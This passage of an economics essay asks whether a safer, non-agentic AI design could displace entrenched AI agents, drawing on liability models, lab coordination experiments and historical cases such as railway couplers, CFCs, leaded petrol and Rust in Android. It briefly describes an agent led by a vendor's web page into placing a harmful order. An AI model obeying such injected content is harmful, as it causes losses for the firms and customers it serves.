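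Victims also have to show who caused the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places a harmful order. The causes may include a vendor's web page, the retrieval system that admitted it, the model that followed it, the authority given to the agent and the review schedule that let the order repeat. If victims could trace only half of accidents to the firm, the damages needed in those cases would double, from about $63 million to $127 million.

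Firms that buy AI will pay more for safety when accidents hurt them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider serving several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and wins business from its rivals, so competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The provider may spend too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

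The second finding matters more for a design like Scientist AI, because a travel agency can add training data but only a developer can build a different kind of model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and counts only the harm an accident does to firms, such as lost reputation or a penalty. Tsoy's model therefore describes the $20 million in the example much better than the $480 million.

### Whether AI will make switching cheap

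The switching cost in these calculations may fall. Catalini and colleagues argue that much of what keeps customers with a supplier is the work of leaving, such as moving old records, updating recurring payments and notifying partners. These tasks have clear tests of success, so agents can do them. An agent could match the old system's data fields to the new one's, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one was stable. Catalini and colleagues expect this to push switching costs toward zero.

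They also list reasons customers would still stay. Some useful history cannot be exported, and business partners may refuse to move. A firm that could easily change its payroll provider may still value the old provider's unbroken record of tax filings and its responsibility for errors. Platforms with years of resolved disputes and fraud cases can also judge new cases more cheaply than a newcomer can.

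The argument seems stronger for swapping vendors than for replacing a design. An agent can check whether a refund payment went through, but it is much harder to check whether a system built on a different principle refuses the right customers, and a firm would want to know that before relying on it. The evidence is also thin. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes related claims about coding agents as "conditional arguments, not observations that customers have left vendors", and notes that someone still has to decide what new software should do and check that it does it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) says that organizations whose agents write their software can become dependent on particular AI models and production environments. Agents could therefore make other software easy to replace while being hard to replace themselves.

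Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, take costly switching as given and ask what it does to safety. In their model, an AI vendor chooses how much to reduce harm, and its customer then chooses how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worthwhile only if evidence of harm gives the customer some recourse, such as compensation or a credible threat to leave. The strength of that recourse is

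δ/(1 + s),

where δ is its strength without lock-in and s is the switching cost. As s rises, the customer monitors less, regulators receive less evidence, and the vendor expects fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm. The vendor still meets the documentation standards that customers require, so its compliance looks the same from outside.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 0.37 with a high switching cost (s = 9) and to 0.27 with a low one (s = 1). Adding strong independent audits to the low switching cost brings it to zero. That last result is due mostly to the audits. In this example, audits less than half as strong would eliminate the harm at any switching cost, while solving the same equations with no switching cost and no audits still gives a probability of about 0.21. The numbers are illustrative and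 the model has only one vendor, so the example shows how the mechanism works but doesn't estimate the size of its effect.

Burnat and Davidson also find that liability tied directly to harm makes the vendor act more safely even if customers monitor poorly. Existing law does not tie liability to harm this directly. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The European Union's revised product liability rules cover software, but claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

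The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Catalini and colleagues predict that s will fall, while Burnat and Davidson work out what happens if it stays high. If s falls, customers will regain some power over vendors, but they will presumably use it mainly to avoid harm to themselves. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy agents they cannot adequately check, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. In the accident example, free migration would cut the liability needed to make a firm switch from $83 million to $28 million, but a firm that bears only $20 million would still keep its agents. With an extra $64 million of liability, it would switch even at the full switching cost.

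## Experiments on whether groups abandon an inferior technology

According to the theory, a group can either get stuck with an inferior technology or escape from it. Economists have tested which happens by paying people to choose between technologies in a laboratory. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they know which technology is better. One research team also gave a better tool to real factories.

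### A head start that did not last

In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran what they believed was the first laboratory test of the QWERTY problem. Eighty people played in groups of four, with two traders of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. Traders earned more if the opposite type chose the same platform and less if the other trader of their own type did. Each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the inferior one, was available for the first five periods, and traders then chose between two platforms in each remaining period.

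Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reprint the payoffs. In one version, each trader earned 9 points a period, after fees, if all four used the superior platform and 7 if all four used the inferior one. A trader who moved alone earned 1. Nobody would gain by moving first, so a group could get stuck on the inferior platform.

None of the sixty markets got stuck on the inferior platform. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, when the superior platform arrived second and cost more, it took four periods to reach 90% of the market. When it arrived first, an inferior newcomer attracted some of its users, but only for two periods. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the lock-in theory should probably be "laid to rest".

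That goes too far, because the head start in this experiment gave the inferior platform no lasting advantage. Players chose again every period and paid nothing extra to switch, and five periods of monopoly did not make the platform any better. In Arthur's terms, its lead went back to zero each time. Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs ruled out gains from learning and from products developed around a technology, and thought it would be easy to choose payoffs that led to lock-in quickly. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that four people who can all see which platform is better will usually all choose it, even if nobody wants to be there alone.

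### One changed payoff

Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 business students in Norway, using the original software and instructions. For 48 of the students, the payoffs were the same as before. For the other 60, Heggedal and Helland raised one number in each payoff table. These are the points a trader earned per period in the version described above, after fees:

| Who else is on the trader's platform | Superior platform | Inferior platform, original | Inferior platform, changed |
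|---|---|---|---|
| All three others | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Both traders of the opposite type | 10 | 8 | 19 |
| One of the opposite type | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| One of each type | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody of the opposite type | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 19 points went to a trader who had both customers on the inferior platform and no competitor there. Even under the original payoffs, a trader in that position did better by staying, which earned 8 points, than by leaving, which earned 1. The change therefore didn't alter anyone's best choice in any situation, so standard theory predicts that it would not affect behavior.

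In markets where the inferior platform had the head start, the superior platform's average share in the last round was 93% with the original payoffs and about 24% with the changed ones. Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat choices that had earned them many points before, so a player who had once earned 19 points on the inferior platform kept going back to it.

These groups failed to settle on the better platform, but they weren't locked in to the worse one. Players switched platforms between periods 27% of the time with the changed payoffs, compared with 4% with the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say that these were not QWERTY outcomes.

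Unlike Hossain and Morgan, they found that a head start matters. When the superior platform came first, its final share averaged 99% with the original payoffs and 51% with the changed ones, compared with 93% and 24% when it came second. Both differences were statistically significant, although each average comes from only four or five markets.

Heggedal and Helland interpret the 19 points as unusually high profits. For AI agents, the equivalent might be the only payment company serving all the shops on an agent platform. It could keep returning to that platform in the hope of similar profits, even if every firm would do better elsewhere.

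### Critical mass and risk

A technology can be better for everyone and still be the riskier choice. *Technology adoption in markets with network effects* (Keser, Suleymanova and Wey, 2012) measures this risk by a technology's critical mass, defined as the smallest share of users that makes it the best choice for everyone else.

Suppose an AI agent is worth 6 units to a firm that uses it alone and 10 if all other firms use agents too. A safer design is worth nothing alone and 12 if everyone uses it. If x is the share of other firms that choose the safer design, and benefits rise evenly with use, a firm prefers the safer design when

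12x > 6 + 4(1 − x),

or when x is more than 62.5%. The critical mass of agents is the remaining 37.5%. A firm that has no idea what the others will do, and so assumes that half will choose each, expects 6 units from the safer design and 8 from agents. Game theorists call agents "risk dominant" in this case and the safer design "payoff dominant", because everyone is better off if all firms choose it.

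In the experiment by Keser and colleagues, players were drawn to the technology with the higher shared payoff, but also to the less risky one. Keser and colleagues also found that a technology's value to a lone user is a good guide to its relative riskiness. A developer could use this finding by making a safer design more valuable to a lone user. If the safer design in the example were worth 6 units alone, its critical mass would fall from 62.5% to 40%, with no change in its value under full adoption.

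Other evidence on risk is mixed. Heggedal and Helland report that in an earlier experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the superior platform's share was around 50–60% when the inferior one was risk dominant, and approached 100% otherwise. But in their own experiment, groups failed at similar rates whether or not the superior platform was riskier. Risk dominance therefore seems to influence choices but not to predict failure reliably.

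A new technology may not need to win most users at once if some are committed to it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, had groups establish a convention, then tested whether a minority could change it. They found that it could once it reached a critical size. Hospitals or banks that insisted on a safer design might act as such a minority, but a laboratory convention is much easier to drop than software connected to a firm's payments and records.

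### Who is willing to go first

Committed users are valuable because most people would rather follow than move first. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016) tested Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model of firms that are unsure of each other's preferences. Each player in a pair received a private number between 0 and 10 for how much they liked a new platform. If both stayed on the old platform, each earned 7. If both moved, each earned their own number plus 2. A player left behind earned 5. Players could move immediately or wait to see what their partner did, and a move was final.

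Heggedal and colleagues varied how much a player earned for moving alone. That player earned their full number in the low-risk version and half of it in the high-risk version. A player with the number 8 would earn 10 if the partner followed. If the partner didn't, the player would earn 8 in the low-risk version or 4 in the high-risk one. The theory predicts that this player will lead in both versions, but players with numbers this high led 92% of the time in the low-risk version and 71% in the high-risk one.

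Players had much less trouble following. Of those expected to wait and then copy their partner, about 90% moved once the partner had moved, and over 90% stayed if the partner stayed. In another session, with 20 students, players could first send each other a free, non-binding message. When both announced that they would move, they nearly always did. Messages helped less when the two players wanted different things.

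Heggedal and colleagues found that insuring early adopters against being left alone reduced overall efficiency, even though the gap between 92% and 71% might seem to support such insurance. A subsidy for players who moved together also reduced efficiency. One reason may be that a leader can pull along a partner who loses more than the leader gains. For example, a player with the number 6 gains 1 point from a joint move, while a partner with the number 3.5 follows to avoid being left behind and ends up 1.5 points worse off than if both had stayed. The game doesn't include people outside the market, whose benefits from a safer AI design could outweigh such losses.

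### A fee that only one side pays

Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2017), in *Adoption of a New Payment Method*, studied a case closer to ordinary business. In each session, seven buyers and seven sellers took part in 20 markets, and each buyer met each seller once per market to trade. A sale using the old payment method, which stood for cash, cost each side 0.5 units. The new method, electronic money, cost each side only 0.1, but sellers had to pay a fixed fee in each market where they accepted it. Before trading, buyers divided their budget between the two methods without knowing which sellers would accept the new one.

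A seller who made all seven sales with electronic money saved 0.4 units per sale, or 2.8 in total, before paying the fee. Each buyer could save the same amount and paid no fee. Arifovic and colleagues tried fees of 1.6, 2.8 and 3.5, and later 4.5. All of these were below 5.6, the combined saving for one seller and one buyer, so full adoption was always best for the group.

When the fixed fee for accepting electronic payments was low, everyone adopted them quickly. When it was high enough, sellers gradually learned to refuse them, and most trade stayed in cash. Buyers and sellers also responded strongly to what they expected each other to do. In an earlier experiment by Camera, Casari and Bortolotti, which had no fixed fee, sellers readily accepted electronic payments whatever buyers did. Arifovic and colleagues think this was partly because those sellers paid nothing up front to accept them.

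At a fee of 4.5, full adoption would leave each seller 1.7 units worse off than with cash and each buyer 2.8 units better off. If each buyer gave a seller 2 units, both would gain, but the experiment's fixed terms of trade prevented this. A shop that has to pay to connect a guardrail that mostly protects its customers is in a similar position to these sellers. Helping shops pay for the connection might increase adoption more than improving the guardrail further.

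### A better cutting die in Sialkot

Players in laboratory experiments decide for themselves, but a firm's owner often relies on employees to judge a new tool. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2015) measured how much this matters in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut by pressing a metal die into sheets of artificial leather. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20–24% of each sheet when cutting them.

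After one of the researchers saw a video of a Chinese factory, the team developed a die that packed the pentagons more tightly. A sheet that had yielded about 250 pentagons now yielded at least 270. The die reduced total costs by only about 1%, but profit margins in the industry were about 8%. The researchers estimated that the median firm would recover the full cost of adopting it in 43 days.

In May 2012, the researchers gave the die and a demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 received nothing. They expected the first group to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm outside that group had also adopted it.

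A few months before that count, the researchers had asked firms with the die why they weren't using it. Ten of the 18 that answered gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. More than 90% of firms in the city paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed them down. In later tests, cutters took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die, about 27% longer than with the old one. Unless the owner raised the piece rate, the die benefited the owner but reduced the cutter's earnings. "I told the owner that it's not going to work," one cutter said in Marketplace's *We don't hate change, but sometimes change hates us*.

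The researchers watched this happen at another firm. A cutter told them privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra pentagons from a sheet, then told the owner that the gain was "only 2 to 4". The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot. The cutter produced 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and the firm adopted the die. The one adopter that had not been given a die was among the largest firms in the city, paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus, and eventually bought 40 of the dies.

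Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners believed cutters who had an obvious interest in the answer. Owners and cutters agree about most new tools, since both want one that speeds up the work and neither wants one that slows it down and saves nothing. They disagree only about a tool that saves material but takes longer. If such tools are rare, trusting the cutter is a sensible rule, even though it fails when one appears.

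In September 2013, the researchers tested their explanation on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded all 31 owners about the die and offered another demonstration. They did nothing more at 16 of the firms. At the other 15, they also explained the conflict of interest and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, each about a month's pay, for showing the owner that they could use the die well. Printers had to adjust their work slightly to the new pattern. To earn the bonus, a cutter had to get 272 pentagons from one sheet within three minutes, with a small margin for error.

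Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five firms in the bonus group had adopted it and none of the others had. The effect was statistically significant even in tests designed for small samples. It was also large compared with the bonuses, since the die saved the median firm about $413 a month.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the money, because owners in the bonus group also received free practice material and an explanation of why their workers might object. Atkin and colleagues argue that neither the extra attention nor help with fixed costs can explain the result. One cutter declined to take part despite the bonus, because his owner would not pay him for the extra panels. He said the money was not worth "all the tensions in future".

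I find no network effect in this case, and the switching costs were small. A free and profitable tool failed because it left the people who had to use it worse off. Similar conflicts could arise over a safer AI design. If a shop pays its staff by the number of refund cases they and their agents close, the staff have a reason to report that a guardrail blocks too many valid claims. Such a conflict could also help the safer design, since clerks who fear that an agent will replace them may prefer a predictor that leaves the decisions to people.

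### When nobody can see which design is safer

The cutter in Sialkot could prove the die's value with one sheet of artificial leather. Robert Gibbons, an economist at MIT, told Marketplace that the benefits of a new technology usually cannot be demonstrated this way, which makes it much harder to win people over with a simple bonus. Protection against rare accidents is especially hard to demonstrate. In the earlier accident example, a firm using agents would have an 82% chance of going ten years without an accident, and a firm using the safer design would have a 98% chance, so most firms would have no accidents with either.

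Two experiments suggest how such uncertainty changes behavior. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey had pairs of players search for compatible platforms without being able to talk. Players coordinated more slowly and less often when compatible platforms sometimes failed by chance than when they always succeeded. Even players whose platforms were probably compatible became more likely to switch after a run of failures. A safer AI design could similarly lose early users after a few unlucky incidents. Players did better with experience, but they could play many rounds in one sitting, whereas a firm might wait decades for an accident.

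The other experiment, by Brindisi and colleagues (2014), resembled the leader-and-follower game, except that players were unsure how good the technology was. Heggedal and colleagues report that the benefits of making the same choice influenced the outcome much less in that experiment. If this carries over to AI, a bank that adopted a safer design would attract fewer followers than the 90% in the Norwegian game, because other firms would doubt that the design was safer.

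Hossain and Morgan's sixty successes are therefore most relevant once every buyer can see which option is better and try it at little cost, a stage that safer AI has not reached. Until then, a developer would need a substitute for the cutter's demonstration. Published tests that expose both designs to the same simulated fraud or attacks could partly fill that role, since they can produce many failures in a few days. Buyers would still have to trust that the tests resemble their own business, and a firm's owner would probably ask the staff who run its agents whether they do.

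## Historical cases in which a late technology displaced an entrenched one

Laboratory groups can abandon an inferior platform in minutes, but a country can take decades to replace its railway cars or petrol pumps. Safer technologies that arrived late have still displaced established ones several times. They replaced hand-operated couplers on American railways, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and leaded petrol. Electric cars now make up nearly all new car sales in Norway and about half in China. Google has sharply reduced one dangerous class of flaw in its Android phone operating system by changing the languages its programmers use. Integrated pest management, an alternative to routine pesticide spraying, has had no comparable success.

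### Couplers and brakes on American railways

In the 1870s, American railway workers joined cars by standing between them as they came together and dropping a pin through a link. Many lost fingers or hands. In 1873, Eli Janney patented a coupler that gripped like two hooked hands. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, the Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept links and pins on its 13,697 freight cars.

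This difference is good evidence of a network effect. Passenger cars seldom left their own railroad, so a company could convert its cars without waiting for others. Railroads constantly exchanged freight cars, so a new coupler was of little use until the cars it had to connect to had one too. Cost also mattered, since Janney's first customer refitted 152 passenger cars but owned 5,000 freight cars. An association of railway-car managers recommended a Janney-type standard in 1887, and the patent holders then waived part of their rights so that other manufacturers could make compatible couplers. In 1888, fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers.

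Railroads had little financial reason to adopt safer couplers and brakes quickly. The economic historian Mark Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 before Congress tightened employers' liability in 1908. At that rate, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 would have cost the whole industry about $62,000, while its lobbyists put the cost of the new equipment at $25–30 million. This comparison omits injuries and the railroads' own gains. Aldrich notes that the equipment raised productivity as well as safety, and that railroads began installing it after 1888, before any federal law required it.

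Much of the pressure for a law came from Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman's hand crushed. In March 1893, Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which gave railroads until January 1, 1898 to fit automatic couplers and set a penalty of $100 for each violation. Employers could no longer argue that a worker injured by unlawful equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job. The act also let a railroad that had fitted enough power brakes refuse cars without them from connecting lines. The network effect now favored the new equipment, because a railroad that kept its old equipment risked losing its connections.

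Only 68% of cars had safety couplers by mid-1898, and the railroads won extensions until August 1900. The injury figures below come from McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, with rates calculated from them:

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed while coupling | Injured while coupling | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29.1 |
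| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11.1 |

The injury rate had already fallen by 40% in 1897, before the first deadline. Railroads were converting in advance, but a depression had also cut traffic, so the new couplers may not account for the whole decline. Later injury rates probably understate the improvement because reporting got better. British railways, which kept manual couplings, offer a rough comparison. By Aldrich's figures, coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen fell from 1.73 to 0.78 in the United States between 1889 and 1901, but only from 0.94 to 0.74 in Britain.

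Air brakes spread less evenly. George Westinghouse patented his first in 1869, and Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* reports that 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars had his automatic brake by 1880. A version suited to long freight trains came only around 1887. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) lists technical problems, regulation and the organization of brakemen among the reasons that freight lagged behind passenger service. Some railroads adopted air brakes without needing a deadline. By 1891, 75–80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had them, according to historical notes published by Stanford University. For the rest, Congress required power brakes on half the cars in each train in 1903, and regulators raised the share to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

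### CFCs and leaded petrol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and non-flammable. By the 1970s, industry used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Refrigerator buyers gained almost nothing personally from a different coolant, and the likely substitutes cost more. DuPont, the largest producer, ended most of its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, when an international agreement looked possible.

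The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Governments tightened it as substitutes proved workable, and rich countries ended almost all production by the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received help from a fund that rich countries paid into. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so producers had little to gain by moving there. Households could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out.

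Some electronics manufacturers saved money because they found they could skip the cleaning step they had used CFCs for. But the main replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners is a powerful greenhouse gas, a problem the treaty's first drafters had not addressed. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down the whole family of chemicals it belongs to as well.

Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. In the United States, the removal of lead began when manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models to meet new emission limits. Lead ruins these converters, so the Environmental Protection Agency required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. The new cars had filler openings too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump.

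Without that rule, stations would have had little reason to install pumps for so few cars, and drivers would not have bought cars they could not refuel. Sellers in the payment experiment by Arifovic and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had to pay a fixed fee before buyers could benefit.

Leaded petrol usually remained a few cents cheaper, and some drivers ruined their catalytic converters by using it anyway. But demand for it fell as old cars were scrapped. In the mid-1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency also cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90%. Refiners could trade their lead allowances, so those that could cut lead cheaply did so first. A US ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, when little was still being sold. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

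### Electric cars in Norway and China

Norway made electric cars cheaper for buyers at the public's expense. The government first waived its heavy purchase tax on them in 1990 and exempted them from value-added tax in 2001. Value-added tax was 25%, so that exemption alone saved the buyer 100,000 kroner on a car priced at 400,000 before tax. For years few people bought electric cars anyway, because the models on sale were small and had a short range. They made up less than 1% of new car sales in 2010. Better models then arrived, and the share passed half in 2020. It reached 95.9% in 2025, according to the Norwegian Road Federation.

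Norway's parliament had set a target of ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2025, but it never banned them. The Norwegian case therefore supports Arthur's conclusion that large subsidies can shift a whole market, although they did so only once electric cars were good enough. Even now, only about a third of the cars on Norwegian roads are electric, because people keep their old cars for years.

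In China, electric cars and plug-in hybrids together rose from about 5% of new car sales in 2020 to about half in 2025. The national government subsidized buyers until the end of 2022 and required manufacturers to earn credits by making such cars. Several large cities rationed number plates for petrol cars and made plates easier to get for electric ones. Many buyers were getting their first car, so they had no habits or home arrangements built around petrol. Fierce competition between Chinese manufacturers also pushed the prices of many electric models below those of comparable petrol cars.

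China's policies took effect while prices were falling, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. But most buyers in Norway had driven petrol cars for years, which shows that first-time buyers are not essential.

### Memory-safe code in Android

Programs written in the older languages C and C++ can read or write parts of a device's memory that they should not touch. Attackers exploit these mistakes to take over phones. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these mistakes before the program runs. Around 2019, Android's developers began shifting new code to memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code in place. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the share below 20% for 2025.

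The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell along with their share, so the share did not fall merely because other kinds of flaw became more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024. Android still has many other vulnerabilities. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports a total for flaws of all kinds, which does not show what share are memory-safety flaws.

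It may seem odd that the number fell so far while most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that old code gets safer with time, because developers keep finding and fixing its flaws. If λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability, then

density after t years = starting density × e^(−t/λ).

Google's simulation uses a vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has 7.4 (e²) times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Using the longer lifetimes from an outside study of open-source software reduces that factor to 3.4. Either way, most flaws are in new or recently changed code, so changing the language used for new code removes most of the problem without rewriting the old code. The old and new languages have to work together, so Google recommended investing in tools that connect them.

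Android's programmers also gained from adopting Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, though programmers may have chosen Rust for the easier jobs. Google based its safety estimate on one near-miss in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. If the Rust code had four more hidden flaws, its density would be one per million, still about a thousand times lower than in the C and C++ code.

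Google controls most of this work and pays for many of the resulting security repairs itself. So it avoided the coordination problem that delayed the railroads and did not need a legal deadline.

AI may also be making it cheaper to rewrite old code. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to translate giflib, an image-processing library, from C to Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the translation was as fast as the original but still needed human oversight. This is only one library, but it is direct evidence that AI can help replace entrenched software with a safer equivalent.

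### Why pesticides stayed

Integrated pest management (IPM) combines several ways of controlling pests, including predatory insects, and uses chemicals sparingly. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemical control still dominates.

As Puffert summarizes their study, part of the explanation is that pesticide drifting from a neighbor's field kills the predatory insects that IPM relies on, which often makes IPM impossible. Those insects also move between fields, so a farmer gains more from IPM when the neighbors use it too. All the farms in an area may have to switch together, and persuading them gets harder as the area grows. Farmers also learn from local experience, which favors whatever method the area already uses. Puffert adds that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken this lock-in.

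Money and skill both favor pesticides over integrated pest management (IPM). *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* points out that farmers do not pay for all the harm that chemicals cause. The chemical industry promotes its products heavily, while much of IPM is knowledge that no company can sell as profitably. An international agricultural assessment published by Weltagrarbericht links reliance on pesticides to a loss of farmers' knowledge about crops and insects. Farmers who have lost that knowledge will find IPM harder to use, while spraying gives quick results.

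Law has not made up for these weaknesses. Since 2014, the European Union has required professional users of pesticides to follow the general principles of integrated pest management, but in 2020 the EU's auditors found that progress had been limited and enforcement weak. It is much harder to establish whether a farmer considered the alternatives before spraying than it was for a railway inspector to see whether a coupler closed without a worker between the cars.

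### Five conditions, and which of them AI has

| Case | What held the old technology in place | Direct gain to the buyer | Who paid | Legal deadline | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US couplers | Railroads exchanged freight cars | Higher productivity, but little gain from converting alone | Railroads | 1898, extended to 1900 | 27 years from patent, 7 from the act |
| CFC substitutes | Wide use in equipment and factories | Little or none in most uses | Producers and customers, with aid to poorer countries | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | 9 years from treaty in rich countries, 23 elsewhere |
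| Unleaded petrol, US | Existing engines, pumps and refineries | Protected the converter in new cars | Refiners and drivers | 1974 for larger stations, 1996 for the road ban | 22 years |
| Electric cars, Norway | Petrol cars and filling stations | Large tax savings and cheaper running | Taxpayers | None, but a 2025 target | From under 1% to 96% of new sales in 15 years |
| Electric cars, China | The same, but with many first-time buyers | Cheaper running and, later, lower prices | Taxpayers and manufacturers | Manufacturer quotas, but no ban on petrol cars | From 5% to about half of new sales in 5 years |
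| Memory-safe code, Android | A very large body of old code | Fewer flaws and less rework | Google | None | From 76% to under 20% of flaws in 6 years |
| IPM | Neighbors' spraying, lost skills and promotion | Uncertain unless neighbors switch | Mostly farmers | EU duty from 2014, weakly enforced | Chemicals remain dominant |

Five conditions seem to explain most of the difference between these outcomes: buyers gain a lot themselves, a rule binds all rivals at once, the old equipment is due for replacement anyway, new users arrive without old habits, and the newcomer takes over new work while the old technology stays where it is. Over the next few years, a safer AI design will probably benefit from many new users and frequent replacement of models. It could also start with new work if it fits existing software. Its developers cannot yet count on buyers gaining much from it themselves, or on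 a rule that binds all rivals.

New users are the most promising group, since most firms still have no agents connected to their payments and records. But there are fewer such firms every year, which is a disadvantage for a design that first goes on sale several years from now.

Unleaded petrol benefited most from scheduled replacement, since each new car added to demand for the new fuel. AI vendors replace their models far more often than drivers replace their cars, which should give a safer design many chances to enter. But the harness, the staff's routines and the connections to other companies may last much longer than any one model. A new agent built around an honest predictor could use these chances only if it was compatible with them.

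Copying Android's strategy of starting with new work is easier than replacing everything. A bank could keep its existing agents and require a safer design for every new process that moves money. But unlike old code, an old agent may not become safer with age, because it is continually exposed to new messages, tools and attackers. Replacing half of all agents would also do less against a catastrophe that a single remaining agent could cause, whereas removing half of a phone's flaws removes a good part of its risk.

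The private advantage of a safer AI design is harder to predict. A guardrail might save a shop money on fraud, but it would also delay some valid refunds. Google adopted Rust for security and was surprised by how much it improved software delivery, so a safer AI design might also have unexpected practical benefits. Its developers should measure speed, errors and rework from the start, since many buyers will care more about these than about rare accidents.

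If no such advantage appears, a safer design will probably displace existing agents only if a rule requires it. A rule binding every competitor would remove much of the commercial penalty for adopting the design first, because rivals could no longer undercut a firm by keeping cheaper, more dangerous agents. But Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act 20 years after Janney patented his coupler and six years after the railways' managers had recommended a standard. Safer AI has no finished product comparable to the coupler and no agreed test for one. A law that only required "safe agents" would be closer to Europe's IPM duty than to the Safety Appliance Act. Inspectors could more easily enforce a narrow requirement, such as an independent check on every payment above a certain size.

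DuPont's renewed research suggests that the prospect of a rule can lead companies to develop substitutes sooner. But its chemists already had candidate compounds, whereas the agentic version of Scientist AI is still a research problem. A rule on AI would also need wide international support or restrictions on market access, since a company can supply an agent from another country.

### Why these successes may mislead

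People remember couplers and unleaded petrol partly because they succeeded, so these cases are no basis for estimating how often a safer latecomer succeeds. A fair sample would include many more failures, such as the proposed alternatives to the light-water reactor, an early nuclear design that still dominates. It would also include Spain's railway gauge, which the country kept because conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion. Thousands of coupler designs failed too, since inventors had obtained more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887.

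Comparisons within a case are less affected by this problem. The Pennsylvania Railroad's different treatment of passenger and freight cars would be informative even if Janney's coupler had eventually failed. So would the difference between Norway's early electric cars and the later ones, which sold under similar tax breaks. These comparisons support the claims about network effects and product quality, but they can't be used to estimate the odds that Scientist AI would displace AI agents.

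In most of these cases, the old technology was also barely improving. The link-and-pin coupler of 1893 worked much like that of 1873, and a CFC molecule cannot be improved. Electric cars competed with petrol engines that were still getting better, but batteries improved faster. AI agents are improving quickly and have far more funding than any non-agentic alternative. If a safer design started two years behind agents and improved at the same rate, it would stay two years behind. To displace them, it would have to improve faster, adopt the agents' advances, or offer something that buyers or governments valued enough to accept the gap.

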